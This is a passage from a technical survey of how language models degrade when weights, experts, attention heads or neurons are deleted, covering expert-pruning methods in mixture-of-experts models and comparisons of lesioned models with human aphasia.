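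DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.6, about as much as LLaMA-2-7B's does when it loses four layers. Perplexity alone would not have revealed that the damaged model failed completely at competition mathematics. In nearly every answer on MATH-500, it repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

The random control matches the number of experts and their layers, but not how the router uses them. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight of the 128 experts in a layer for each token, so an expert handles one token in 16 on average. The router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores on the first token. Random experts contribute less to that token, so the control can't separate the effect of losing the massive activation from the effect of losing everything else the super experts do there.

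The attention measurements support the sink explanation for super experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing the three super experts eliminated the massive activations and cut attention to the first token by around 90% across the layers. This differs from what Yu and colleagues found after deleting super weights, perhaps partly because about a quarter of the massive activation remained in Llama-7B.

In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) zeroed single weights within Qwen3's three super experts. This destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text and reduced its attention to the first token. The other mixture-of-experts models in the test stayed coherent after the same procedure, although they also had activation spikes. Wesel suggests that Qwen3's method of balancing work across experts lets them specialise more, but did not test this.

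Mixture-of-experts models are not generally safe from small deletions, so the post's title is too optimistic if it implies that they are. Su and colleagues found that removing one particular expert of Mixtral's 256 cut its average score from 67.8% to 49.4%. Removing a random expert from the same layer left the score at 67.7%. Spreading the work over many experts can stop a model from depending on a single weight, but the model can still depend on a single expert. Methods for pruning experts therefore need to protect the "super experts", the few whose removal does this kind of damage.

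### Do newer designs remove the weakness?

If attention sinks exist because heads have to spend all their attention, a design that lets heads spend less should make them unnecessary. One approach is a learned sink, an extra number b in the softmax that belongs to no token:

weight_i = e^(logit_i) / (e^b + Σ_j e^(logit_j))

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as computing ordinary attention weights and multiplying them all by a gate between 0 and 1:

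gate = Σ_j e^(logit_j) / (e^b + Σ_j e^(logit_j))

With 20 irrelevant tokens at a logit of 0 and b = 6, the gate is 20/423, or about 0.05. The head adds as little of these tokens' content as it did with the sink token, but without a massive activation. McClendon and colleagues cite earlier evidence that massive activations do not form when a model's attention has explicit learned biases.

Gated attention instead multiplies each head's output by a gate computed from the current token's vector. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) found that separate gates for each head greatly reduced attention sinks and massive activations. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), these gates cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activation from an average of about 1,053 to about 94. When all heads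 shared one gate, massive activations shrank but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested several designs by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are in each model.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
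| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| One gate per head, computed from the current input | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate per head, independent of the input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

All these models predicted text about equally well, so a model can work without massive activations, or without most of its attention sinks, if it learns to do so from the start of training. A trained network collapses after a deletion because its other weights have adapted to these activations and sinks. The second and third designs also show that attention sinks can form without very large activations.

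These measurements make it plausible that gated models are less fragile, but they don't establish it, because they concern attention and activation sizes in intact models. Deleting a few weights from a gated model would test this directly. Some other part, such as the gates themselves, could be critical.

The best direct evidence comes from Gemma-2, a family of Google models with an extra normalisation after every attention block and MLP. This limits how much any one block can add to the residual stream. Oh and colleagues found almost no loss when they applied their usual deletion to these models, even when they switched off many more than five neurons. Zeroing all the weights that drive the neurons in the chosen layer also caused no noticeable loss. Gemma-2 also had no attention sinks in their tests, so we can't tell whether its robustness comes from the limit on each block's output or from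 the absence of sinks.

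## How many experts can a mixture-of-experts model lose?

A mixture-of-experts model can usually do without any one expert, apart from the few super experts. Engineers would like to delete many at once, because each token uses only a few experts in each layer but all of them have to be kept in memory. *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, where experts hold 116 of the 122 billion parameters. Deleting half the experts would reduce the model's memory use from about 240 GB to 125 GB.

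Some recent models keep nearly all of their coding ability after losing half their experts, while several smaller ones can no longer do school mathematics. The outcome depends on the model, how the engineer chooses which experts to remove, and how the remaining experts are weighted.

### What happens when an expert is removed

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and the router picks two for each token. A softmax turns the router's scores into probabilities. If the exponentials of the scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the router picks A and B. The layer adds a weighted sum of their outputs to the residual stream:

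x_next = x + g_A · A(x) + g_B · B(x)

The gate weights g follow one of two rules, depending on how the developers trained the model. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2 use the router's probabilities directly, so the weights here would be 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 0.7. Qwen3 and IBM's Granite models renormalise by dividing each weight by the sum, so the weights would be 0.57 and 0.43, which add up to 1.

The usual way to delete expert B has three steps:

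1. Mask B's score by setting it to minus infinity, which makes its exponential 0. The other probabilities become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.
2. Let the router pick the two highest, which are now A and C. C takes B's place.
3. Compute the gate weights by the model's own rule. A model that uses probabilities directly gives A and C weights of 0.57 and 0.29. A model that renormalises gives them 0.67 and 0.33.

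The token loses B's output and gets C's instead, although the router had ranked C lower. A's output also counts for more than before.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, compare this method with three others. Freezing keeps the router's original choice of A and B but sets B's output to zero. Renormalising the survivors does the same and then scales up the remaining weights until they add up to 1. Unnormalised re-routing brings in C but keeps the original probabilities as weights. In the example, the methods give these weights:

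| Method | Model trained on direct probabilities | Model trained with renormalised weights |
|---|---|---|
| intact | A 0.40, B 0.30 (sum 0.70) | A 0.57, B 0.43 (sum 1) |
| mask and re-route | A 0.57, C 0.29 (sum 0.86) | A 0.67, C 0.33 (sum 1) |
| freeze | A 0.40 (sum 0.40) | A 0.57 (sum 0.57) |
| renormalise the survivors | A 1.00 (sum 1) | A 1.00 (sum 1) |
| unnormalised re-routing | A 0.40, C 0.20 (sum 0.60) | A 0.40, C 0.20 (sum 0.60) |

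### The weighting rule can matter more than the deletion

Cheng and colleagues used the sum of the weights to predict which method would work worst for each kind of model. In a model trained on direct probabilities, renormalising the surviving experts' weights makes their combined output much larger than what the later layers received in training. The sum in the example rises only from 0.7 to 1, but real layers have more experts and a smaller initial sum. If a router spread its probability evenly over 64 experts, the top eight would add up to 0.125, and renormalising would multiply their output by eight. In a model trained with renormalised weights, re-routing without renormalising makes the experts' combined output too small.

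They tested the prediction on five models. In each layer, they deleted the half of the experts with the lowest activations on a sample of web text, and the deleted experts were the same for all four methods. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Trained on | Intact | Mask and re-route | Freeze | Renormalise the survivors | Unnormalised re-routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
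| OLMoE-1B-7B | direct probabilities | 10.9 | 233 | 799 | 16,073 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | direct probabilities | 9.0 | 45.2 | 17.2 | 258,622 | 16.6 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | renormalised weights | 7.9 | 44.3 | 113 | 74.0 | 10,302 |
| Granite-3.1-1B | renormalised weights | 9.2 | 73.3 | 256 | 187 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | renormalised weights | 8.0 | 10.9 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 112 |

The prediction held for all five. DeepSeek-V2-Lite gives the clearest comparison, because freezing and renormalising leave the same experts running. Renormalising alone raised perplexity from 17.2 to 258,622. With only an eighth of the experts deleted, it raised perplexity to 354.

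The wrong weighting rule harms a model even when no expert is missing. OLMoE normally runs eight experts per token. When Cheng and colleagues let it run 16, its perplexity stayed at 10.8, but renormalising the 16 weights raised it to 88.8. Before deleting experts, an engineer should check whether the developers renormalised the weights, and do so only if they did. Otherwise, a collapse after pruning may come mostly from the weighting rather than the lost experts.

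The right rule does not guarantee a useful model. Freezing half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts less than doubled its perplexity, but its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 25.0% (the guessing rate) and its GSM8K score from 66.2% to 0.4%. OLMoE's GSM8K score fell from 36.2% to zero under all three methods that Cheng and colleagues tried on it.

### Ranking the experts

To choose which experts to delete, engineers run the intact model on a sample of text, called the calibration set, and score each expert. They then delete the lowest-scoring experts, usually the same share in every layer.

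The simplest score is frequency, the number of calibration tokens that the router sends to an expert. It ignores what the expert does with them. REAP, a widely used method from 2025, measures how much the expert adds to the layer's output when it runs:

REAP score = average of g · |f| over the tokens that use the expert

Here g is the expert's gate weight and |f| is the length of its output vector. Suppose one expert handles 1,000 tokens with a gate weight of 0.1 and outputs of length 2, while another handles 50 tokens with a gate weight of 0.5 and outputs of length 4. Their REAP scores are 0.2 and 2.0. Pruning by frequency would delete the second expert, while pruning by REAP score would delete the first.

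REAP scores each expert separately, although the experts in a layer work in groups and some pairs run together far more often than chance would predict. Deleting both members of such a pair takes two contributions away from the same token. HOPE, the method that Tseng and colleagues introduced in September 2026, includes this effect. For every pair of experts it computes

F_ij = average of (g_i · |f_i|) · (g_j · |f_j|) over the tokens that use both

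It then looks for the set of experts with the smallest sum of F_ij over all pairs in the set, including each expert paired with itself.

Suppose three experts always contribute 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 when they run, and we must delete two of them. REAP deletes the first two. Suppose also that the first two always run together, and the first and third never do. The total for the first two is then 1.0² + 1.1² + 2 · (1.0 · 1.1) = 4.41, while the total for the first and third is only 1.0² + 1.2² = 2.44, so HOPE deletes the first and third instead. In GLM-4.5-Air, one of the models Tseng and colleagues tested, the terms for pairs of different experts were on average a third as large as the terms for single experts.

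There are about 6 × 10^75 ways to choose half of a layer's 256 experts, so HOPE can't try them all. It solves an easier problem in which an expert can be partly deleted, then rounds the answer. Tseng and colleagues prove that the total limits how large the error can be, but the limit is loose. It is calculated for the worst-case replacement experts, because the actual replacements depend on the final choice. It also uses only the lengths of the outputs, so two experts count as reinforcing each other even if their outputs point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

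They tested the methods on three models without retraining. SWE-Bench Pro consists of problems in real software projects that take many steps to solve. The table shows the percentage solved after pruning with coding exercises as the calibration set.

| Model | Intact | Method | 10% deleted | 25% deleted | 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.8 | frequency | 42.8 | 42.5 | 34.1 |
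| | | REAP | 41.5 | 42.7 | 36.2 |
| | | HOPE | 43.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 50.2 | frequency | 51.5 | 52.0 | 45.7 |
| | | REAP | 49.3 | 47.2 | 39.6 |
| | | HOPE | 52.4 | 52.3 | 43.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 28.7 | frequency | 27.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| | | REAP | 33.2 | 34.1 | 26.9 |
| | | HOPE | 32.9 | 32.8 | 28.9 |

All three models did at least as well after HOPE deleted a quarter of their experts. Tseng and colleagues suggest that some of the deleted experts had only added noise on these tasks. The choice of method mattered more at 50% deletion, where the smaller Qwen model stayed at its original level with HOPE but lost more than five points with REAP. The same model, when intact, scored 64.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. With REAP, it stayed at that level up to 30% deletion, then dropped to 41.9% at 40% and 28.5% at 50%. With HOPE, it still scored 62.4% at 40% deletion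 and 48.0% at 50%.

HOPE had the best average rank of the five methods compared, but it did not always win. For the larger Qwen model at 50% deletion, a simpler score that adds up the lengths of each expert's outputs gave 48.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with HOPE's 43.8%. The comparison also didn't include random deletion, so it can't show how much better any of the methods is than deleting experts at random.

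### The calibration text decides which skills survive

Tseng and colleagues repeated the pruning with a second calibration set, made of transcripts of an AI agent repairing software. The table shows how Qwen3.5-122B-A10B then did on the GSM8K mathematics problems with half its experts deleted. The intact model scored 94.2%.

| Method | Calibrated on coding exercises | Calibrated on repair transcripts |
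|---|---|---|
| frequency | 90.7 | 2.5 |
| total length of outputs | 93.9 | 50.0 |
| REAP | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| HOPE | 95.2 | 93.9 |

Frequency and total length are sums over the calibration text. An expert that helps with word problems may rarely run on repair transcripts, so it gets a low sum and the engineer deletes it. REAP and HOPE average only over the tokens that use an expert, so a rare expert with a strong effect can score highly. Both still depend on the choice of text. For HOPE, only about three quarters of the experts deleted under one calibration set were also deleted under the other, while repeated samples from the same set gave almost identical choices.

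The effect also appears when engineers prune neurons inside experts instead of removing whole experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, removed half of the neurons in the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B. With calibration text from 11 subjects, the pruned model solved 4.0% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. When they removed the same number of neurons by the same method, but used only the five subjects that involve writing out an answer, it solved 66.8%.

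Someone who needs only one skill from a model can exploit this dependence. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) do this for translation in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*.

### Skills do not follow expert boundaries

Zhou and colleagues also asked whether subjects such as medicine or mathematics have their own neurons. They scored each neuron by its total contribution over a sample of text on the subject:

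importance = √( Σ (p · a)² ) · |w|

Here p is the gate weight of the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activation, w is the vector the neuron writes, and the sum runs over all tokens. They took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each subject. In six models, two samples of text on the same subject shared 58 to 74% of their top neurons, while samples on different subjects shared 15 to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

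For a typical subject, 13 to 23% of the experts held 66 to 83% of the neurons that were important for that subject alone. These experts also contained neurons for other subjects, so deleting a whole expert tends to damage several skills at once. The skill that an engineer wants to remove usually has neurons in other experts too.

Pruning neurons across expert boundaries could in principle avoid this. The version of the method that sums importance over subjects preserved 91 to 98% of the models' original performance with three quarters of the neurons kept, and 61 to 88% with half kept. But neuron pruning did not consistently beat whole-expert pruning. On 11 tests, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 74.7% intact, 71.9% after losing a quarter of its neurons under a variant that balances the subjects, and 69.0% after losing a quarter of its experts under REAP. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with half removed, REAP did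 better, averaging 60.8% against 52.7% for neuron pruning. Zhou and colleagues used existing REAP versions of these models, so differences in calibration text may account for part of both gaps.

### Do the scores identify the experts that matter?

All these scores are measured on the intact model. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict what happens when an expert is removed. They tested four statistics on OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite: how often the router uses an expert, the average size of its activations, how much those activations vary, and its average gate weight when it runs. At each of 200 positions in a text, they ranked the active experts by one statistic. They ablated the top-ranked expert, then separately the bottom-ranked one, and compared the increases in loss.

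If a statistic worked, removing the expert it ranked highest would reliably do more harm than removing a lower-ranked one. This wasn't true of any of the four statistics, in any model or at any of the five tested layers. Even the router's weight for the current token, which can't be known when pruning, predicted the harm only weakly and only in OLMoE's last layer.

A second experiment suggests why. Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of OLMoE's eight active experts in one layer, starting with those that had the highest gate weights. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven raised the average loss by less than 0.083 (less than 9% in perplexity). In the last layer, removing two raised the loss by 0.155 (17% in perplexity), and removing seven raised it by 0.431 (54%). They describe the last layer as breaking when two experts are removed, although a 17% rise is small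 compared with the collapses in other deletion experiments.

The tolerance applies to one layer at a time. When Cheng and colleagues ran OLMoE with two active experts instead of eight in all 16 layers, its perplexity rose from 10.9 to 55.7. This means its loss rose by 1.63, or about 0.1 per layer, so damage that is barely noticeable in one layer can become serious when it occurs in every layer.

Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning methods succeed because most experts in these layers are redundant, so any method of choosing which experts to delete looks good. Cheng and colleagues' random deletions support this for OLMoE. With a quarter of the experts deleted, after masking and re-routing, three random sets gave perplexities of 18.3 to 18.6, slightly better than the 23.6 from deleting the least active experts. At 50%, the gap widened, with 86 to 106 for the random sets and 233 for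 the least active experts.

The conclusion does not extend to all models. In Granite-3.1-3B, deleting the least active quarter of experts gave a perplexity of 12.9, while deleting three random sets gave 20.8, 24.8 and 746. The draw that gave 746 may have included something like a super expert, but the other two were also clearly worse than deleting the least active experts. The large gaps between methods in GLM-4.5-Air also show that a model's survival can depend on the score used to choose which experts to delete. A statistic that fails to predict one expert's effect on one token may still help avoid the worst choices when half the experts are deleted. Engmann and colleagues also did not test REAP or HOPE, which combine gate weight and output size.

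### Are there separable groups of experts?

Anyone who wants to remove a capability needs to know whether some group of experts serves that capability and little else. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this in Cohere's Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. Eight of these experts run for each token, alongside one that always runs. They first recorded which experts the router favoured for mathematics, code, general questions, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. For each of these six areas, they chose the 16 experts most strongly associated with it and registered the choice before deleting anything.

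To count as a module, a family had to meet two conditions. Deleting it had to raise the loss on its own subject more than deleting 16 random experts did, by a margin of two standard deviations. It also had to raise the loss on each related subject by at most a third as much as on its own. A stricter version required both conditions to hold after allowing for sampling error.

| Family | Rise in loss on own subject | Threshold from random deletions | Largest rise elsewhere | Simple test | Strict test |
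|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | pass | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | fail | fail |
| mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | pass | fail |
| code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | fail | fail |
| general | 0.10 | 0.19 | not applicable | fail | fail |

Only Arabic passed the strict test. Deleting its family raised the perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. Deleting five of the six families had a real effect on their own subjects, so the failures were mostly due to poor selectivity. Spanish and code were almost exactly at the threshold of the simple test, and slightly different data could have reversed both results.

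The result for the mathematics family also depended on the measure. Deleting it looked fairly selective when measured by the loss on worked solutions, but it lowered scores by 16 points on a mathematics test and 11 points on a general one. Those tests had only 25 and 80 questions, respectively. Salomone and colleagues suggest that a language with its own script is easier to separate than a skill such as mathematics, which uses reasoning that other tasks also need. This remains a guess, since there was only one passing family.

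Removing even the Arabic module raised the loss on English text by 0.43, which means a perplexity about 54% higher. Part of that increase probably comes from losing any 16 of 128 experts. The choice of families may also be a weakness. For each family, Salomone and colleagues appear to have masked the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, but expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next. Choosing experts separately for each layer might reveal more separable groups.

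To check that their analysis could find structure, they applied its routing part to Qwen3-30B-A3B. The sets of experts favoured for different languages overlapped much more with each other (0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the sets for other tasks (0.19). In Command A+, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40. Models therefore differ in how much their experts specialise, but this check compared only which experts the router uses and didn't test the effect of deleting them. On present evidence, an engineer can't assume that a finished model has a removable group of experts for a given skill, which is one reason to consider adding new experts to hold hazardous knowledge instead.

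### Training experts to work in groups

Standard training does little to group experts by subject. The router chooses experts for each token independently, and a load-balancing penalty pushes it to use all of them about equally. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found that the experts in a standard model handled different kinds of tokens, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Text on any subject contains all of these, so the model needs most of its experts to process it.

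EMO changes the routing during training so that all tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts. For each document, the model

1. averages the router's probabilities over all tokens,
2. puts the d experts with the highest averages into the pool,
3. masks all the others and renormalises the probabilities within the pool, and
4. lets each token pick its eight experts from the pool.

Because a document usually stays on one subject, experts that often share a pool come to specialise in related subjects, without anyone labelling the documents. The pool size is chosen at random for each document, from eight to all 127 selectable experts. A model trained with a fixed pool size did less well when later run with a larger or smaller set of experts. Wang and colleagues also had to apply the load-balancing penalty across many documents at once, because applying it to only a few would have spread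 each document's tokens over many experts and worked against the pools.

Wang and colleagues trained an EMO model and a standard one on the same trillion tokens. Both models have 14 billion parameters and use about one billion of them for each token. With all experts available, the two performed similarly. The EMO model scored 42.8% on MMLU and the standard model 42.4%, though the standard model was slightly ahead on most of the other tests. Wang and colleagues then kept only the experts that the router favoured for one subject, such as physics or history, and tested the reduced model on that subject.

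| Experts kept | Drop with EMO | Drop with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (32 of 128) | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% (16 of 128) | about 3 points | about 15 points |

Because the scores started low, the contrast is sharper than it looks. On MMLU, a drop of 15 points would take the standard model to about 27%, close to guessing. EMO scored 39.9% with 16 experts and 36.1% with eight, the smallest number the routing allows. A few example questions were enough to identify the right experts for a subject. A more complex selection method improved the standard model's scores with larger subsets of experts but did not prevent the steep decline, so the difference between the models came mainly from training.

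Using document pools only at the end of training can still provide part of their benefit, so a developer might be able to make an existing model more modular without repeating its whole training. Wang and colleagues took the standard model and used document pools only in a final stage of 50 billion tokens. With 32 experts, the resulting model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO. With all its experts, the resulting model scored 42.3%.

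Small subsets of experts did worse on MMLU's miscellaneous category, where they fell behind models of the same size trained from scratch. This would be expected if experts specialize by subject, because a mixed set of questions draws on many groups of experts.

Wang and colleagues suggest that users could also switch off groups of experts, such as those with biomedical knowledge that someone might misuse. Their experiments test the reverse, keeping one subject's experts and discarding the rest. A model can pass that test even if other experts also store the subject's knowledge, and that knowledge would remain after the subject's own experts were switched off.

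## What does a damaged language model write?

Perplexity and test scores measure how much harm a deletion does, but two models with equally bad scores can fail in different ways. One may repeat a comma until it reaches the length limit, while the other writes grammatical sentences with no content.

The table shows outputs from three 2026 studies. The Gemma examples come from *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. Those for OLMo and its mixture-of-experts counterpart, OLMoE, come from Wang, Zheng and colleagues' *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. Those for Llama and Pythia come from *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*. In Gemma's MLPs, an "up" matrix computes a value for each neuron, a "gate" matrix computes a factor that multiplies it, and a "down" matrix writes the result to the residual stream.

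| Failure | Output | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| one word repeated | "the. the. the. the." | Gemma-3-1B, gate matrix of the first layer zeroed |
| one sentence repeated | "The boy is pushing the girl.", again and again | Gemma-3-1B, key matrix of layer 12 zeroed |
| fluent but empty | "She has a thing. The boy has a thing." | Gemma-3-1B, up matrix of layer 8 zeroed |
| broken fragment | "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." | Llama-2-13B-chat, 101 of 1,600 heads off |
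| clipped answer to "How are you today?" | "Yes" | OLMoE, 2% of experts damaged |
| off-topic answer to the same question | "You are not an AI model." | OLMo, 2% of MLP units damaged |
| web advertisement instead of a sandwich recipe | "Click Here To Buy Now!" | Pythia-6.9B, 1% of the weights zeroed in each of 32 matrices |

### Random tokens and loops

A damaged model may write random tokens or repeat the same words, depending partly on how it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Removing the first layer spreads the probability over many tokens, so the output is close to random. Other damage concentrates the probability on a few common words, so the model repeats them.

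*Artificial Aphasias* gives an example of the second case. After the researchers zeroed the gate matrix in Gemma's layer 10, the average log-probability per token of transcripts from healthy speakers rose from −11.27 to −8.54, making each token about 15 times as probable on average. Judged by perplexity on these transcripts, the damaged model would have seemed better than the original. The researchers attribute the rise to the damaged model putting more probability on articles and forms of "to be", which are common in any text.

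Whether a model loops also depends on how its tokens are picked. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a model can easily get stuck in a loop. A repetition penalty makes loops less likely by lowering the logit of every token that has already appeared. With a penalty of 1.25, a logit of 10 becomes 8. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* used this penalty because, without it, GPT-2 XL and three Pythia models looped on a storytelling prompt even when intact. A loop is therefore evidence of damage only if the intact model doesn't loop under the same settings. The loops after super experts were removed meet this condition, since the intact DeepSeek-R1 solved nearly all the same problems.

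### Terms from the study of aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out function words, but they understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but with little content and many wrong words, and they understand others poorly. Anomic aphasia, usually the mildest type, mainly causes trouble finding words.

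Neurologists have long inferred what a brain region does from the symptoms that follow an injury to it. Researchers who ablate neural networks reason similarly, and several groups have borrowed the clinical tests. They also use AphasiaBank, a database of transcribed speech from people with and without aphasia.

### Damaging one matrix at a time

*Artificial Aphasias* covers five versions of Llama, Gemma and OLMo, each with about a billion parameters. The researchers damaged one matrix in one layer at a time by setting a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its weights to zero. They did this for the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and the three MLP matrices. Each damaged model answered 20 prompts, such as describing a scene, repeating a sentence or naming the animal with a mane. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each of the 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms.

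At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage. MLP damage led to more answers that were vague, formulaic or off topic, while attention damage affected fluency and the form of words relatively more. Damaging the gate matrix often reduced the output to punctuation or a repeated function word.

These differences, averaged over many models, are small. The largest was 2.7 percentage points, in how often the meaning was unclear. Given the symptom rates for one damaged matrix, a classifier correctly classified the damage as attention or MLP only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

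The symptoms also depended on the depth of the damage. Missing function words and very short sentences were most common after damage to the first layers. Unclear meaning and invented words came mostly from damage to the first half of the network, and false starts peaked when the damage was about 60% of the way through. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect on the symptoms. Some of these peaks are based on rare events, because symptoms of fluency appeared at an average rate of only 1.4% and errors in the form of words at 0.2%.

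Larger models needed more damage before symptoms appeared. In Qwen2.5-7B, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Zeroing a quarter of the gate weights in several layers at once caused loops in 41% of answers, while the same damage to the key matrices caused them in 2%.

The same scorer also marked 6,000 AphasiaBank texts, 1,000 for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from speakers without it. The table shows the percentage of texts with each symptom.

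| Symptom | AphasiaBank | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| unclear meaning | 45.2 | 14.4 |
| trouble finding words | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| empty speech | 14.1 | 0.2 |
| off topic | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| repetition loops | 10.9 | 43.4 |

Patients' symptoms also tend to occur together. In a subset that speech experts annotated, 33 pairs of symptoms were clearly linked in the human texts, compared with three in the models' texts. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted the template for a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did.

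Much of the difference between the models and patients existed before any damage. On prompts that called for a few sentences, loops, formulaic phrases and off-topic answers appeared at an average rate of 33.4% in the damaged models and 32.3% in the intact ones, compared with 14.2% in human narratives. The damaged average understates what severe damage does because it includes mild damage and damage to late layers, which had little effect. The high rate of loops comes mainly from using small models with greedy decoding and no repetition penalty. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced the number of symptoms by 81%.

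The symptom list also misses the worst failures. Zeroing the key matrices in Gemma's first 13 layers reduced its answers to almost nothing. A second scorer, checking for ten of the symptoms, found at least one symptom in 20% of these answers, the same as for the intact model. A clinical checklist only works if there is speech to assess, and an answer of two or three words contains very little. Scores for single symptoms are also unreliable, since a Qwen model that marked some of the same answers agreed with Gemini hardly more than expected by chance.

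### Choosing the damage to match a type of aphasia

Wang and colleagues instead started from a type of aphasia and looked for the parts to damage. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 313 samples from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's. They scored each unit (an expert in OLMoE, a group of MLP neurons in OLMo) by adding up the magnitude of gradient times weight during this training. Then, in the original model, they overwrote the highest-scoring 0.5% to 2% of units with random weights. In OLMoE, 2% is about 20 of the 1,024 experts.

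They measured the result with a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test. It combines scores for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into an Aphasia Quotient from 0 to 100, and clinicians diagnose aphasia below 93.8. The quotient fell steadily as they damaged more units. It fell further when they damaged the chosen units than when they damaged the same number of random ones, and the gap was widest at the higher levels of damage. With 2% of its units damaged at random, OLMo still answered "How are you today?" with "I am fine, thank you" and asked the question back.

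The random control shows that the chosen units matter, but it doesn't show that they matter specifically for one type of aphasia. Units with large gradients and weights may be important for any text. Fine-tuning a third copy on healthy speech and damaging its top units would test this, much as Li and Subramani compared one task's components with another's. In OLMo, damaging either the Broca units or the Wernicke units lowered the quotient to similar levels. In OLMoE, damaging the Wernicke units did more harm, which is some evidence that the two sets differ.

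The quotient also measures how severe the aphasia is, but not which type it is. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Broca-like from Wernicke-like sentences, but they used it to check the fine-tuned copies, not the damaged models. The main evidence that damage produced the intended type is therefore a few sample answers. The diagnostic threshold is also of little use here, because the intact models scored barely above it, between 93.97 and 94.82.

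### Telling aphasia from machine failure

A test designed for patients can be misleading when applied to a language model, because it has no category for tokenizer errors or web advertisements. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, shows this problem in a 2025 method from a different group, which deletes weights from a model and labels its answer by the patient group whose transcripts it resembles most. The method labels the intact Pythia-1.4B as having Broca's aphasia when it tells the story of Cinderella, and the intact Pythia-6.9B as having anomic aphasia when it explains how to make a sandwich.

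The researchers trained a classifier with an extra class, "model scrambles", for output that no patient would produce. Its other classes are healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, and a combined class for anomic and conduction aphasia (in which people have particular trouble repeating what they hear). Of 47 answers from models damaged by the older method, it labelled 35 as scrambles, eight as healthy speech and four as aphasic, with all four in the combined class.

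They then used the classifier to guide a new search, called CLAMP, for attention heads to switch off. For a given model, prompt and target type, CLAMP

1. switches off each head alone and ranks the heads by how probable the classifier finds the target type in the resulting answer,
2. switches off heads together in that order until the probability exceeds 50%, and
3. restores every head that it can without the probability dropping to 50% or below.

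Across 11 models, two prompts and three targets (any aphasia, Broca's or Wernicke's), CLAMP reached the target in 54 of 66 cases. The other 12 ended in scrambled text. Some lesions needed fewer than ten attention heads, while one in Pythia-6.9B needed 578 of 1,024. Two human experts agreed with the classifier's labels on 90% of the damaged models' answers.

But the search optimises one answer to one prompt, and it can try thousands of combinations. On other prompts, the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced their intended type in only one of 184 answers. Across all the successful lesions, the median score on 15 short comprehension and repetition questions fell from 8.5 to 4. When the same model and prompt had both a Broca and a Wernicke lesion, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one. A person with Broca's aphasia has it whatever the topic, so these lesions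 look more like general language damage that happens to give a Broca-like answer to one prompt.

The classifier correctly identified only 38% of Wernicke transcripts in the strictest held-out test. It also labelled "You have to ask for it!", a complete, grammatical sentence, as Broca-like.

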